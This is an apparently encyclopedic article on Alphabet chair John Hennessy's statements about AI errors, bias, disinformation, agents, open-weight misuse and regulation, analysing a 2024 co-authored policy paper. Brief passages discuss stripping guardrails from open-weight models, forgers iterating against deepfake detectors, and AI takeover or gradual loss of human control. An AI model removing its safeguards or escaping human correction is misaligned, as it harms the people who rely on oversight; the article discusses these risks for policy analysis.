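# John Hennessy on AI risks, misuse and regulation

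## Hennessy's role at Alphabet and the record of his statements

John L. Hennessy is an American computer scientist, a former president of Stanford University and the chair of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Since February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he has commented publicly on the errors AI systems make, how people could misuse them and the role governments should play. He has mostly done this in passing, during wide-ranging talks and interviews.

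He made his name in computer architecture, the design of processors. He and David Patterson of the University of California, Berkeley, shared the 2017 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for work on processors that run a small set of simple instructions very fast. He also co-founded two chip companies, MIPS Computer Systems and Atheros Communications, according to *John Hennessy*, a profile by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. He was president of Stanford from September 2000 to August 2016. He still holds a chair there and directs Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a graduate scholarship program. His expertise is more in the hardware that AI runs on and in leading a large institution than in machine learning.

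Hennessy joined Google's board in 2004 and became lead independent director in April 2007 and chair of Alphabet in January 2018, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). He was almost certainly still chair in December 2026, since he signed that proxy statement as chair on April 24 and shareholders re-elected him as a director in June with about 85% of the vote. When Google reshuffled its AI leadership in August, Demis Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, not of Alphabet. He stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and also became Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

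### What the chair decides

The chair of a company's board leads its directors, who oversee the management but do not run the company day to day. Hennessy is an independent chair, meaning that he is not part of the management and meets the stock exchange's tests for having no compromising ties to it. The press has sometimes got this wrong. *Alphabet Names John L. Hennessy As Executive Chairman* (Vanian, 2018) gave him the title of his predecessor, Eric Schmidt, but an executive chairman is part of the management. Alphabet describes Hennessy's role as non-executive and pays him accordingly. For the year to June 2025, he received $100,000 in cash and a $500,000 stock grant, $175,000 more in total than an ordinary outside director.

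Hennessy's powers as chair are mostly procedural. He draws up the board's agendas and presides when the independent directors meet without Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, or other managers. He also heads the two-person committee that vets board candidates and evaluates shareholder proposals, several of which concerned AI in 2026.

The larger powers belong to the full board, which has ten members including Hennessy. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, last revised in January 2026, make the directors responsible for choosing the chief executive, evaluating strategy and overseeing risk. Some of this work falls to committees Hennessy does not sit on. Since October 2025, a Risk and Compliance Committee of three other directors has had the job of evaluating the company's positions on legislation and regulation, though any director may attend its meetings. Hennessy also could not overrule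 the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the shareholder votes, a majority between them. His 20,624 voting shares carry far less than 1% of the votes.

Hennessy describes his role modestly. In *The Review Interviews President Emeritus John Hennessy*, published by the student newspaper The Stanford Review, he corrected a questioner who had credited him with leading Alphabet, saying that "the management team really leads the company" and that he tries to "provide some useful input". This is accurate about the daily running of the company but understates the power of the board, which can replace the chief executive.

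Under Alphabet's guidelines, "management speaks for the company". The chair is the board's contact with stockholders, and the company expects directors who meet other outside groups to coordinate with management. Hennessy's public remarks are therefore not statements of Alphabet policy. But he still has a stake in the company, because he owns its stock and has a duty to the other stockholders.

### The statements since 2023

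The main items, in order of date, are these:

- February 13, 2023: an on-stage interview with the Axios journalist Kia Kokalitcheva at TechSurge, a summit that the venture capital firm Celesta Capital held in Mountain View, California. There is a partial transcript in Celesta Capital's *Tech Trend Outlook* (2023), along with a video, and there are several press reports, the fullest being SiliconANGLE's *Salad shooter* (2023).
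- 2023: a talk for TDK Ventures, the investment arm of the Japanese electronics company TDK.
- November 2, 2023: an episode of the podcast The Playbook, *The Future of Tech, Philanthropy, and AI with John Hennessy* (2023), with short show notes.
- December 2024: a paper with nine authors, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, by Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024).
- Apparently January 2025: a new-year essay for Knight-Hennessy Scholars.
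- 2025 and April 2026: signed letters to shareholders, the first in Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) and the second in the 2026 proxy statement.
- Undated, probably late 2025 or early 2026: the Stanford Review interview, in question-and-answer form.
- April 18, 2026: a 45-minute podcast conversation, The Brand Called You's *AI, Leadership, and the Future* (2026), with show notes.

The date of the Stanford Review interview is inferred from two remarks in it. Hennessy calls the 2017 transformer paper, in which Google researchers introduced the design behind today's language models, "eight or nine years old". His interviewer refers to a recent deal to sell Google's AI chips to Anthropic.

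### Quotation, paraphrase and show notes

The best evidence of Hennessy's views is what he has said at length in his own words, so the Stanford Review interview and the Celesta transcript are the strongest sources. The transcript covers only part of the conversation, but Celesta Capital also posted a video of the whole. The wording in the press differs slightly from the transcript. SiliconANGLE quotes him as calling ChatGPT "confident even when it's wrong", while the transcript has a longer sentence with the same meaning. He may have made the point twice, or the reporter may have shortened the quote.

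Hennessy spoke at TechSurge less than a week after Google stumbled in introducing Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's reporter raised the suspicion that a Google figure has reason to doubt a competitor's product, and granted that "there may be something to that". This does not make Hennessy's criticism wrong, and he applied it to Google's own technology as well. But it is a reason to give more weight to points he repeated later, when Google had its own products to sell.

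Paraphrase is weaker evidence, and the same talk provides a good example of why. Several outlets reported that Hennessy had said when chatbots would become useful:

| Source | What it attributes to him |
|---|---|
| CNBC's report, as copied by Newsio (2023) | Generative AI is one to two years from being truly useful to the broader public |
| SiliconANGLE | Useful business applications could come in as little as a year or two; mainstream use needs more guardrails |
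| Celesta Capital (partial transcript) | "It's early days yet", with no number of years |

The two reporters give the same number but disagree on what it applies to, and neither quotes the sentence in which Hennessy gave it. Neowin then retold CNBC's story under the headline *Even Alphabet's chairman thinks ChatGPT-like chatbots are a long ways away*, which on its own makes him seem much more skeptical than he was. The article's text gives "up to two years", which is not long, especially for someone who had spent four decades in computing.

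In SiliconANGLE's article, the word "guardrails" appears outside the quotation marks, so it is the reporter's word. It usually means technical limits inside an AI product, though people also use it loosely for laws. Its use in the article is therefore not evidence that Hennessy was calling for regulation in February 2023.

Hennessy's forecasts also change when others report them. In the transcript, he discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across a broad range of intellectual tasks. He says some in his field had thought it was 40 or 50 years off, and that "everybody's horizon has moved in by probably 10 or 20 years". He is partly describing the mood among computer scientists. SiliconANGLE presents the same numbers as his personal prediction about the "singularity", the point at which AI exceeds human intelligence.

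Podcast show notes are weak evidence of Hennessy's views. The notes to The Brand Called You list "agentic models", drug discovery and robotics among the topics, which is evidence that the subjects came up but not of what he said about them. The notes to the 2023 episode of The Playbook mention the AI revolution's "breathtaking pace", but that is the host's phrase. The recordings are better evidence because they contain Hennessy's own words.

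Hennessy signs the letters to shareholders, but they are weak evidence of his personal opinions because he writes as chair, on behalf of the other directors, to report to investors and ask for their votes. The 2026 letter's mention of the board's oversight of "responsible AI development" therefore belongs with Alphabet's positions.

Gaps in the record are harder to interpret than any of these texts. The Stanford Review asked Hennessy far more about students, semiconductors and free speech on campus than about the dangers of AI, so if he did not mention a risk or a bill in that interview, it does not follow that he thinks it unimportant or agrees with Alphabet about it.

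### The paper with nine authors

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, at about 30 pages, is the longest text on AI and society to which Hennessy has put his name in these years. It is also the hardest to use as evidence of his own views, because he shares authorship with several others. He and his co-authors wanted a range of backgrounds in the group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court who became president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Jeff Dean was Google's chief scientist but has since left the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Andy Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, and Pelonomi Moiloa runs a South African company that builds AI for African languages. Finale Doshi-Velez of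 Harvard works on AI in healthcare, Sanmi Koyejo works on trustworthy AI, and Emma Pierson was a professor at Cornell. David Patterson, who shared the Turing Award with Hennessy, was also a distinguished engineer at Google.

Three of the nine had positions at Google or Alphabet, and three more had ties to other AI companies (Cuéllar sat on the board of Inflection AI). That does not discredit the paper, but two-thirds of the group behind its recommendations on regulation had ties to the industry.

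The authors worked on it as volunteers for nine months and interviewed two dozen experts. They talked to Barack Obama about governance, his former national security adviser Susan Rice about security, the Nobel laureate John Jumper about science and the novelist Neal Stephenson about entertainment. Eric Schmidt, Hennessy's predecessor as chair, advised on several topics, and they consulted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on information and news. The paper's website, Shaping AI, lists Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, among the people who gave feedback. None of these people signed the paper, and being thanked does not show that they agreed with it.

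Cuéllar and colleagues state in their acknowledgements that the views are their own and "do not necessarily reflect those of their employers, companies, and institutions". The list of institutions that follows includes Alphabet and Google. The paper is therefore not a statement of Alphabet's policy. The disclaimer does not specify what each of the nine contributed, and the order of the first eight names is alphabetical, so it does not indicate their roles. Patterson comes last, a place that in computer science often goes to the person who led the work.

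Hennessy accepted the text as a whole by signing it, including its search for a middle course between a hands-off approach and overregulation, but that does not make every sentence his own view. A point is much safer to attribute to him if he also makes it elsewhere in his own words. The paper deliberately leaves AGI aside, apart from noting that progress toward it could speed up both the benefits and the risks the paper describes, so it does not show how worried Hennessy is about more powerful systems.

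### Basic terms

Most of Hennessy's statements concern large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, which lets them answer questions and write. Likely text can be false, so these models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false or invented content as fact. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked for Google, said at the same TechSurge summit that he had asked ChatGPT for his own biography and it "got a bunch of things wrong".

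Someone who believes such a biography and passes it on is spreading misinformation, which is false information shared without intent to deceive. If someone has a model write a false biography to damage a rival, that is disinformation. It is also misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. The distinction matters for policy because a more accurate model would reduce misinformation but might do nothing about disinformation, since the user wants the text to be false.

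Two more terms have become more important since 2023. An AI agent takes actions, such as running software or making purchases, with little step-by-step human direction, so its mistakes can have effects before anyone reads its output. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run or alter the model, which is useful to researchers and small companies but also lets users remove the developer's guardrails.

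## The dangers he names: errors, bias, disinformation and misuse

Hennessy's most persistent worry about AI is that it states falsehoods with confidence. When Kokalitcheva asked him at TechSurge in February 2023 whether ChatGPT impressed him, he praised its command of language but said it is "always confident that it has the right answer even when it doesn't", according to Celesta Capital's transcript. He treated this as a flaw of the technology rather than of one company's product, because such models "can't tell whether they actually have the right answer". Unlike a person, who usually gives some sign of being unsure, a chatbot states a wrong date as confidently as a right one, so the reader gets no hint about what to check.

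Earlier that month, Google had previewed Bard with an advertisement in which the chatbot incorrectly answered a question about NASA's James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell 9%, and Google employees called the presentation "rushed" and "botched", according to Coleman in *Google didn't believe Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product yet*. Hennessy told CNBC that Google had hesitated to turn its technology into a product because "it didn't think it was really ready for a product yet". He said nobody wants to release a system that "either says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things". SiliconANGLE reported that he also urged the tech industry to take more care over its effects on civil society.

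This explanation was convenient, since it made a late product look like a responsible one. It also described a policy that Google had already dropped. The advertisement showed that the errors remained when the company announced Bard. But the competition had changed, and Coleman describes the launch as a response to ChatGPT's popularity. Google could still have had good reasons to wait, even if it then hurried for bad ones, and the Bard error supports what Hennessy said about the technology even if it undercuts what he said about Google. He kept making the point once Google had a chatbot to sell. In a short essay for Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025), he wrote that engineers must worry about whether an AI system is guiding them in the right direction.

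His main remedy in 2023 was better training data. He suggested at TechSurge that developers might train models on a curated part of the web instead of all of it. Later that year he told an audience at TDK Ventures that the internet contains "a lot of garbage", but that Wikipedia is good training material because it is largely accurate. "Can you make a smaller model and train it better?" he asked, according to TDK Ventures' *Next-Level Computing Will Overcome Energy Limits*. He also wanted models that specialize in particular tasks.

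Vint Cerf, who spoke at the same summit, gave a reason to doubt that clean data is enough. He compared ChatGPT to a salad shooter, which slices vegetables and throws them together, because it mixes up facts that were correct in their original contexts. In his own essay for Jamieson and colleagues, Cerf explained that a model can combine words from different contexts into a false assertion. A model trained only on accurate biographies could therefore still give one person another's degree. Hennessy's preference for small models is also in tension with his remark at TechSurge that each jump in a model's size seemed to bring new abilities.

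By December 2024 he had co-written a more practical proposal involving retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and uses them to write its answer. For schools, Cuéllar and colleagues suggest tying a chatbot's answers to textbooks and similar sources. The model can still misread a textbook, but a teacher can check the answer against the book.

### Bias in machines and in juries

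Nicolas Sauvage, the president of TDK Ventures, asked Hennessy whether limited training data might make models more biased. The question was a fair challenge to the case for curation, since whoever picks the data also picks whose experience the model learns from. Hennessy distinguished societal bias from algorithmic bias. Societal bias is already in the data, so the answer to a question about race and income could reflect the bias in American records. Algorithmic bias arises when the system makes the bias in its data worse and so predicts something too often or too rarely.

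If 60% of the people a company hired in the past were men, a system that recommends men 60% of the time reproduces the company's record, including any prejudice in it. If the system recommends men 90% of the time because a man is usually the safer guess, it adds algorithmic bias. Better records would help with the societal bias but might not remove the exaggeration.

Hennessy then said that the people whom such systems might replace are biased too, and that nobody knows what their biases are, whereas "at least with AI, I can test for bias". He asked the audience to imagine telling jurors they had to take a test for biases that make a conviction more likely. He also expected AI to become better than today's psychological tests at uncovering people's unconscious biases.

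He is right that a model is easier to test for bias than a juror. A researcher can give it the same case a thousand times and change only the defendant's race, which nobody can do with a juror. But courts do question jurors about their prejudices, if crudely, and a jury disbands after one trial, while a biased model may repeat its mistake in every case it handles. A good average score can also hide failures for particular groups, so Cuéllar and colleagues want developers to measure results for each group separately. They cite speech recognition that worked less well for Black speakers and genetic risk scores that were less accurate for people of non-European ancestry. They also warn against simply deleting race or sex from the data, because a model can often reconstruct them from other details, and deleting them sometimes makes the bias worse.

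The paper also warns of a commercial form of bias, in which companies might let sponsors pay for AI answers that favor the sponsors' products or viewpoints. Hennessy signed the paper even though he chairs a company that earns most of its money from advertising.

### "Don't trust the code"

Sauvage also asked whether the world would still need good programmers. Hennessy said it would for the foreseeable future, and advised, "Don't trust the code." He cited a paper by Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer, on the mistakes language models make when writing programs. In TDK Ventures' paraphrase, Hennessy also argued that people assume the models are infallible because nobody wants to read code that someone or something else wrote.

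The warning is about people as much as models. A program can run well and still have a security hole that its user may not notice until an attacker finds it. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, similarly wrote in her essay for Jamieson and colleagues that computer scientists are as prone as anyone to assume a computer's answer is right. She worried most about students, who may never write enough code on their own to develop a sense for when something is wrong.

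Hennessy's advice is stricter than the paper he later co-signed. Cuéllar and colleagues want careful trials before anyone deploys AI widely in high-stakes fields, but they list AI tools for programmers as a lower-risk use that can be evaluated through the market and observational studies. They cite a Microsoft study in which programmers finished tasks 56% faster with AI. Customers notice speed immediately but are much worse at noticing insecure code, so the market seems a poor way to assess the problem Hennessy raised at TDK.

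### Detecting disinformation

The paper's discussion of information and news also centers on trust. Cuéllar and colleagues argue that people expect tools to be reliable and therefore trust AI too much. Their examples include a system that recommends an unsafe drug dose and one that finds only some of a patient's tumors. The radiology error may be harder to guard against, because the tumors the system does find give the doctor a reason to believe it.

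The authors propose that AI systems show how confident they are in an answer and cite their sources. A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers marked "90% sure" are correct. Hennessy complained in 2023 that models could not determine when their answers were right, so a confidence figure based on such a model's own judgment could make overtrust worse. Citations are safer because readers can check them. The authors also hope for ways to examine a model's internal workings and check, for example, whether it is improperly taking race into account or even lying.

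These measures do little against deliberate deception, so the paper turns to detection. OpenAI had built a tool that recognized 98% of the images made by its own generator, DALL-E, and wrongly attributed only 0.5% of non-AI images to DALL-E. The tool did worse on images from other companies' generators.

Even the good results need careful interpretation. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images come from DALL-E and the rest are ordinary photographs. The tool would catch 98 of the 100, but it would also flag about 50 photographs, so about a third of the images it flagged would be real. That may be acceptable for choosing which images to investigate, but it is not good enough for calling a politician's photograph a fake without further evidence.

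The authors reason that if every company built an accurate detector for its own generator, investigators could identify many deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). But publishing the detectors would help forgers. A forger could run a fake through the detector, alter it slightly and repeat until it passed, and each attempt would cost almost nothing.

Their solution borrows from the fight against doping in sport. International organizations would hold the detectors and keep them from the public. Political watchdog groups and law enforcement agencies could submit an image and receive an estimated probability that it was fake. Anti-doping bodies also store athletes' samples for years so that better tests can expose past cheating, and the authors think that later checks on old images could deter forgers in the same way. If generators also watermarked their images, the watermarks could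 identify the customer who made a fake.

But secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check how often the organization was wrong. The organization would also be slow by the standards of an election, and a ruling that arrives after the vote may punish the forger but does not help the voters. The largest gap is that the plan needs the cooperation of whoever makes the generator. Athletes have to submit to testing in order to compete, but a forger can avoid the cooperating companies by running an open-weight model and removing any watermarking.

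The authors also put some hope in AI as a defense. They cite an experiment in which an AI system suggested more diplomatic wording to people on opposite sides of an issue, who then understood each other better. They also cite work by Costello and colleagues in which conspiracy theorists often changed their minds after an AI system presented them with evidence. Hennessy makes the same point in his own new-year essay for Knight-Hennessy Scholars, *The role of leaders in shaping AI's transformative impact*. He calls misinformation, disinformation and bias "significant threats" to civic discourse, but says AI can help people identify misinformation, talk to each other more constructively and choose better information.

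The essay follows the paper closely, so it is not independent evidence for the claim, but it shows that he was willing to make the claim alone. The claim is plausible. A system that can argue someone out of a conspiracy theory can presumably also argue someone into one, and which it does depends on who runs it.

### Agents, open-weight models and misuse

In 2023 Hennessy mostly discussed chatbots, which produce text for a person to read. His April 2026 podcast conversation with Stephen Ibaraki included a segment of about three and a half minutes on open-source AI, autonomous systems, safety and regulation. According to the host's notes in The Brand Called You's *John L. Hennessy, Chairman of Alphabet Inc*, agents such as OpenClaw, open-source software that can act on a user's behalf, evoke "both excitement and concern". The notes also mention a narrowing performance gap between proprietary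 and open-source models, security risks, and unintended consequences when AI systems train in real time. They do not separate Hennessy's worries from Ibaraki's.

The 2024 paper gives a firmer idea of what he has endorsed. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that large numbers of agents could behave unexpectedly when they deal with each other on behalf of their users, and could make some malicious activities easier. They also expect machines to trust too readily, as people do. An agent that books travel might, for example, accept a false price or a fake confirmation from another agent and pay before its user sees anything. They therefore want ways to assess whether an agent used its information well and acted in a trustworthy way.

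They say that releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, can encourage innovation but may also help adversaries, and that much depends on the license, the built-in safeguards and how much the developer discloses. Both the benefits and the risks grow as open-weight models catch up with closed ones in performance. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to stop, because a company can block a customer from its online service but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

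The most serious forms of misuse in the paper are cyberattacks and the design of specialized weapons. The authors worry that people will remove a model's guardrails to develop better ways of breaking into computer systems. They treat failures in power grids and air traffic control as a separate danger, since an AI system that manages them could cause an accident without anyone intending harm. In his own essay, Hennessy says that society should address misuse "with the same rigor as any other unlawful activity". That is sensible for fraud, where the police can pursue the offender afterwards, but less reassuring for an attack on a power grid by someone in another country.

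### The person who checks the AI

Hennessy's preferred safeguard for most of these problems is to keep a person involved. At TechSurge he called AI an "amplifier of human ability" and imagined people improving an imperfect draft or slide. At TDK he said that in many areas AI should advise a person who makes the decision. He would welcome a system that examined all the available health data before a diagnosis. But he would want a person to tell him that he had a terrible disease, a preference that has nothing to do with the system's accuracy.

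In his essay for Jamieson and colleagues' book, Hennessy described machine learning as a scout that finds new approaches to engineering problems, such as battery materials that avoid some of the downsides of lithium. Checking its predictions, he wrote, "will likely require human intelligence for some time to come". He and 23 others also wrote a chapter in the book on protecting scientific integrity, which grew out of meetings in late 2023 and early 2024. The short essay is better evidence of his own view.

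Cuéllar and colleagues justify the safeguard by arguing that people and AI systems tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch the other's. They put the share of incorrect diagnoses in the United States at about 15%. Suppose that a doctor has that error rate, that an AI system gets 10% of cases wrong and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be wrong in only 1.5% of cases, but in another 22% exactly one of them would be wrong, and the doctor would have to work out which. A doctor who always deferred to the AI would be wrong 10% of the time, and one who always overruled it would be wrong 15% of the time. The benefit of the team therefore comes entirely from the doctor's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, which overtrust weakens.

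The evidence in the paper is mixed. In one study of skin cancer, AI assistance raised the share of cancers that clinicians correctly diagnosed from 81% to 86%, and it helped less experienced clinicians more. In another study, language models alone did better than doctors using them. The authors see this conflict as a sign that people and AI systems need better ways of working together. That may be right, but the second result also directly challenges the idea that adding a person makes a system safer, because a person can make a good system worse by overruling it when it is right.

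Rules that require human review are also hard to apply well when reviewers have little time. According to the paper, Brazil's supreme court introduced scores of AI programs because of a backlog of 80 million cases, and a human judge must review all AI material. That backlog also gives the judge a reason to read quickly. Agents make the problem worse, because approving every step removes much of the benefit of using an agent, and reviewing only the result may be too late.

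One of the paper's better ideas is an AI tool that checks a journalist's draft instead of writing it. The proposal follows an account of how the news site CNET secretly used AI to write dozens of stories and then had to publish long corrections. The tool would highlight claims it could not verify and show conflicting sources, but leave the text alone. The journalist would still have to judge each warning, but could focus on particular sentences instead of searching a page of fluent prose for errors.

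The authors also want randomized trials before AI is widely deployed in high-stakes fields, and monitoring afterwards. This proposal is the strongest part of their case for human checking, provided the trials compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Without the AI-only group, nobody can tell whether the person is catching the AI's errors or adding new ones.

### Artificial general intelligence

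The dangers above come from systems that already exist or that seemed close when Hennessy spoke. Cuéllar and colleagues set AGI aside because their subject is current and near-term AI. They still say that AGI deserves the attention it gets, given its large potential effects for good and ill, and they "applaud the serious investigations" of it.

At TDK in 2023, Hennessy was more dismissive of the idea of an AI takeover. According to TDK Ventures, he had halved his earlier estimate of 20 to 40 years until machines reach general intelligence, and he thought that within a decade even experts across several fields would be unable to tell computer intelligence from human intelligence. He added that this "doesn't mean that AI will start replicating itself, unplugging humans, and replacing them".

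Taken literally, the remark means only that general intelligence would not necessarily lead to a takeover, and he could still think one is possible. The write-up includes no argument for this claim, and the image of machines unplugging people is easy to dismiss. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, could also happen gradually, as companies and governments hand over decisions that they later find hard to take back. Others at Google have spoken more bluntly. Sundar Pichai called the underlying risk of catastrophe "actually pretty high", as PPC Land (2025) reported, and Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) that the odds of human extinction were "not zero".

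A single remark from 2023 is weak evidence of what Hennessy thinks now, but there are other sources. In October 2024 he gave the scientific publisher Elsevier an hour-long podcast interview, *In conversation with John Hennessy* (2024). Its chapter list shows seven minutes on the challenges and future of AI and under two on its ethics and regulation. His 2026 workshop slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, take a computer architect's approach to the subject, with figures on chips' energy use and the rising cost of training. He may also deal with the risks in private. Google (2026) describes an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, but does not name the directors on it.

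## How much government regulation he supports

Hennessy supports some government regulation of AI, but not a comprehensive new law covering every use. The only detailed account of this position is the 2024 paper he wrote with Cuéllar and seven others. They worry that people who work on AI are splitting into a laissez-faire camp and one that calls for "government overregulation". They want governments to apply existing laws to most uses of AI and write new rules only for the gaps.

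There is a strong case for this, because most laws prohibit a harm whatever tool causes it. A company that cheats its customers commits fraud whether a salesman or a chatbot tells the lie. Courts have spent decades working out what counts as fraud, and the agencies that regulate medicine or banking know those fields better than a new AI agency would. A general AI law would also have to define AI, and a definition written for the chatbots of 2023 might fit the agents of 2026 badly. Cuéllar and colleagues similarly warn that a fast-changing technology is harder to govern than its particular applications.

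### The seven principles

The paper offers policymakers seven principles:

1. Weigh the benefits of AI as well as the risks.
2. Assess its effects across society and publish the results, so that individuals and advocacy groups can alert policymakers to problems.
3. Apply existing law where possible.
4. Fill the gaps with carefully designed new policies.
5. Reduce bias, mainly by having regulators encourage good practice in training and testing.
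6. Invest in national security, in research infrastructure for universities and in public-interest uses of AI that the market neglects.
7. Keep revising policies as the technology changes.

In June 2024, Google's president of global affairs published the company's own list, *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024).

Some of the paper's principles, such as considering AI's benefits and being willing to revise rules, are compatible with almost any policy. The authors' example of balancing benefits and risks is more informative. They want governments to gradually expand the situations in which self-driving cars may operate, and to leave unusual ones to human drivers. Hennessy is not neutral here, because Alphabet owns the driverless taxi company Waymo. But the example implies quite a lot of regulation, since somebody has to decide which situations the cars are ready for.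 California's state agencies do this through permits, which companies need before carrying passengers without a driver. The authors do not suggest permits for language models.

### Existing law first

Cuéllar and colleagues find that existing laws apply to AI in many fields. Tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully harm them, makes a company liable if it takes unreasonable risks by using AI in a service such as accounting. Fraud and securities laws apply whether or not AI is involved. The Food and Drug Administration already regulates medical devices that contain AI, and international humanitarian law still governs certain military decisions.

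The authors want the law to hold AI systems to "at least the same legal standards as human decision-makers", so that nobody can use AI to avoid responsibility. Otherwise a firm could replace an accountant with software and deny responsibility when a mistake by the software ruins a client. The words "at least" leave room for a stricter standard, but the authors do not say when one would be appropriate.

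This approach demands a lot of judges and officials. To decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a court has to ask what a careful company would have done, and a new technology has little established practice to go by. The authors accept that policymakers will need more technical knowledge and that public agencies will need skilled staff and computing power. A government that adopted the approach without paying for these would have laws it could not enforce well.

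In 2023 Hennessy asked whether people who generate text or images should pay the creators whose work trained the model, and how anyone would trace what was owed. Existing law gives no clear answer. "We've got a bunch of societal issues we have to figure out," he said, according to TDK Ventures. He returned to fair compensation for data creators at a Silicon Valley conference in September 2025, according to TMTPOST's *The Explicability of AI Models is a Key Challenge in High-Impact Fields*. He proposes no law in either report. The 2024 paper suggests a tool that would detect the use of copyrighted work and pass money to the owners, but a court or legislature would first have to decide when they are owed anything.

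### What falls in the gaps

The main gap the authors see is in AI that manages critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. They want it tested for safety and security, and equipped with backups and fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. They also want countries to work out how the most advanced models could help adversaries carry out cyberattacks or design weapons, and to reduce those risks. Testing and design changes would make it harder to remove a model's guardrails. They also accept limits on open-weight releases, if the limits preserve as much of the benefit of openness as possible.

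Cuéllar and colleagues do support new rules, but vaguely. They call testing for critical infrastructure "crucial" without specifying who would do it, what a system would have to achieve or what would happen if it failed. They also tie the testing to AI deployed in places like control towers, which is a much narrower demand than testing every frontier model before release.

They suggest that careful interpretation of existing law might handle "80% to 90%" of the policy challenges, but they don't show how they arrived at the figure or say what counts as one challenge. Even if the figure is right, it could mislead, because the challenges differ so much in size. If existing law handled 90 of 100 challenges, and each of the other ten could do ten times as much harm as each of the 90, those ten would account for more than half of the potential harm. The gaps they identify include cyberattacks and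 failing power grids, so the remaining 10% to 20% may well matter more.

### Audits and a public-private partnership

An audit would let an outsider check whether an AI system meets a standard. The paper cites existing frameworks, including Canada's directive on automated decision-making and guidelines under the European Union's AI Act, but criticizes their procedures as often vague. The frameworks may not specify how expert the auditor must be, which tests to run or what to report. Two auditors could therefore examine the same hiring system, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the rules.

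Hennessy and his co-authors want government and industry to settle these details together. They make this one of 18 research goals, for which they plan prizes of at least $1 million each, funded by people who got rich in the computer industry. So far, then, they are asking for a workable method of auditing, not for a law that requires companies to be audited. It makes sense to develop the method first, but voluntary audits will tend to miss the companies that most need them.

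They also propose a broader public-private partnership, which would remove bureaucratic obstacles, ensure safety and inform policymakers and the public. They reason that the US government paid for the atomic bomb and the moon landing, whereas private industry pays for AI and employs most of the talent. Officials do need that expertise, but the partnership's aims can conflict. For example, a privacy rule that stops a hospital from sharing its records protects patients but hinders developers, and the authors do not say who would settle such conflicts.

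### A lender that rejects applicants unfairly

Suppose a mortgage lender's AI rejects 18% of Black applicants but 10% of white applicants with similar finances. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibit racial discrimination in mortgage lending, and neither makes an exception for software. The 1974 act also entitles rejected applicants to know the specific reasons for their rejection. Under the paper's principle, the lender could not avoid responsibility by blaming the model.

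Proving discrimination is the harder problem, because a rejected applicant sees only her own letter. US lenders report their mortgage decisions by race, but the public data leave out credit scores, so a lender can reply that the applicants it rejected were riskier. New rules would help if they required lenders to test their models on each group before using them and to open the models to auditors. Hennessy's argument that AI is easier to test for bias than people are supports such rules, because it is reasonable to demand more of a model if it can be tested in ways a loan officer can't. The paper recommends only that regulators "encourage" good practice.

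The applicant's right to reasons also depends on whether the technology can provide them. According to TMTPOST, Hennessy told the 2025 conference that in medical diagnosis and other high-impact uses "the model is going to have to explain somehow", and that research on this was at an early stage. He was describing a technical need, but lenders are already legally required to give applicants reasons.

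Enforcement of existing law can also weaken. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers some policies with a discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it. Bias in AI models is usually unintended in this way. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but an approach that relies on existing law also depends on whether the government in power enforces it.

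### An altered model used for an intrusion

Suppose someone removes the guardrails from an open-weight model and posts the altered version online, and a stranger uses it to break into a hospital's network. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes the break-in a federal crime whatever tool the intruder used. If the police can identify and arrest the intruder, no new law is needed.

Existing law is much weaker against the person who altered the model, who may have violated only its license unless prosecutors can prove that he or she intended to help criminals. The hospital could sue the original developer for taking an unreasonable risk. But it would have to persuade a court that the developer is responsible for what two other people did deliberately, and courts have not settled how tort law applies to open-weight models.

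Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a useful rule would have to apply before release. The developer might have to measure how much the model helps an attacker once its guardrails are removed, and withhold it if it helps too much. Cuéllar and colleagues supply most of the reasoning for such a rule, because they want both testing and limits on how easily people can turn open models to harmful uses, but they do not call for mandatory tests before release. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires AI firms to report incidents to the state, according to Fortune (2025). Such reports would help officials prepare for the next attack but would come too late to protect the hospital.

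### What he wrote alone

In his new-year essay, Hennessy asks for less than the paper does. He wants "governance structures to ensure AI complies with existing laws and ethical standards", and he wants society to pursue misuse as rigorously as other unlawful activity. This covers the first half of the paper's proposals. He does not mention safety testing, audits or limits on open-weight models, and he mentions new policies only to hope, in general terms, that they work for the common good.

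Hennessy's comparison of misuse with other unlawful activity holds only if the misuse is already illegal. The hospital's intruder is breaking the law, but the person who removed the guardrails may not be.

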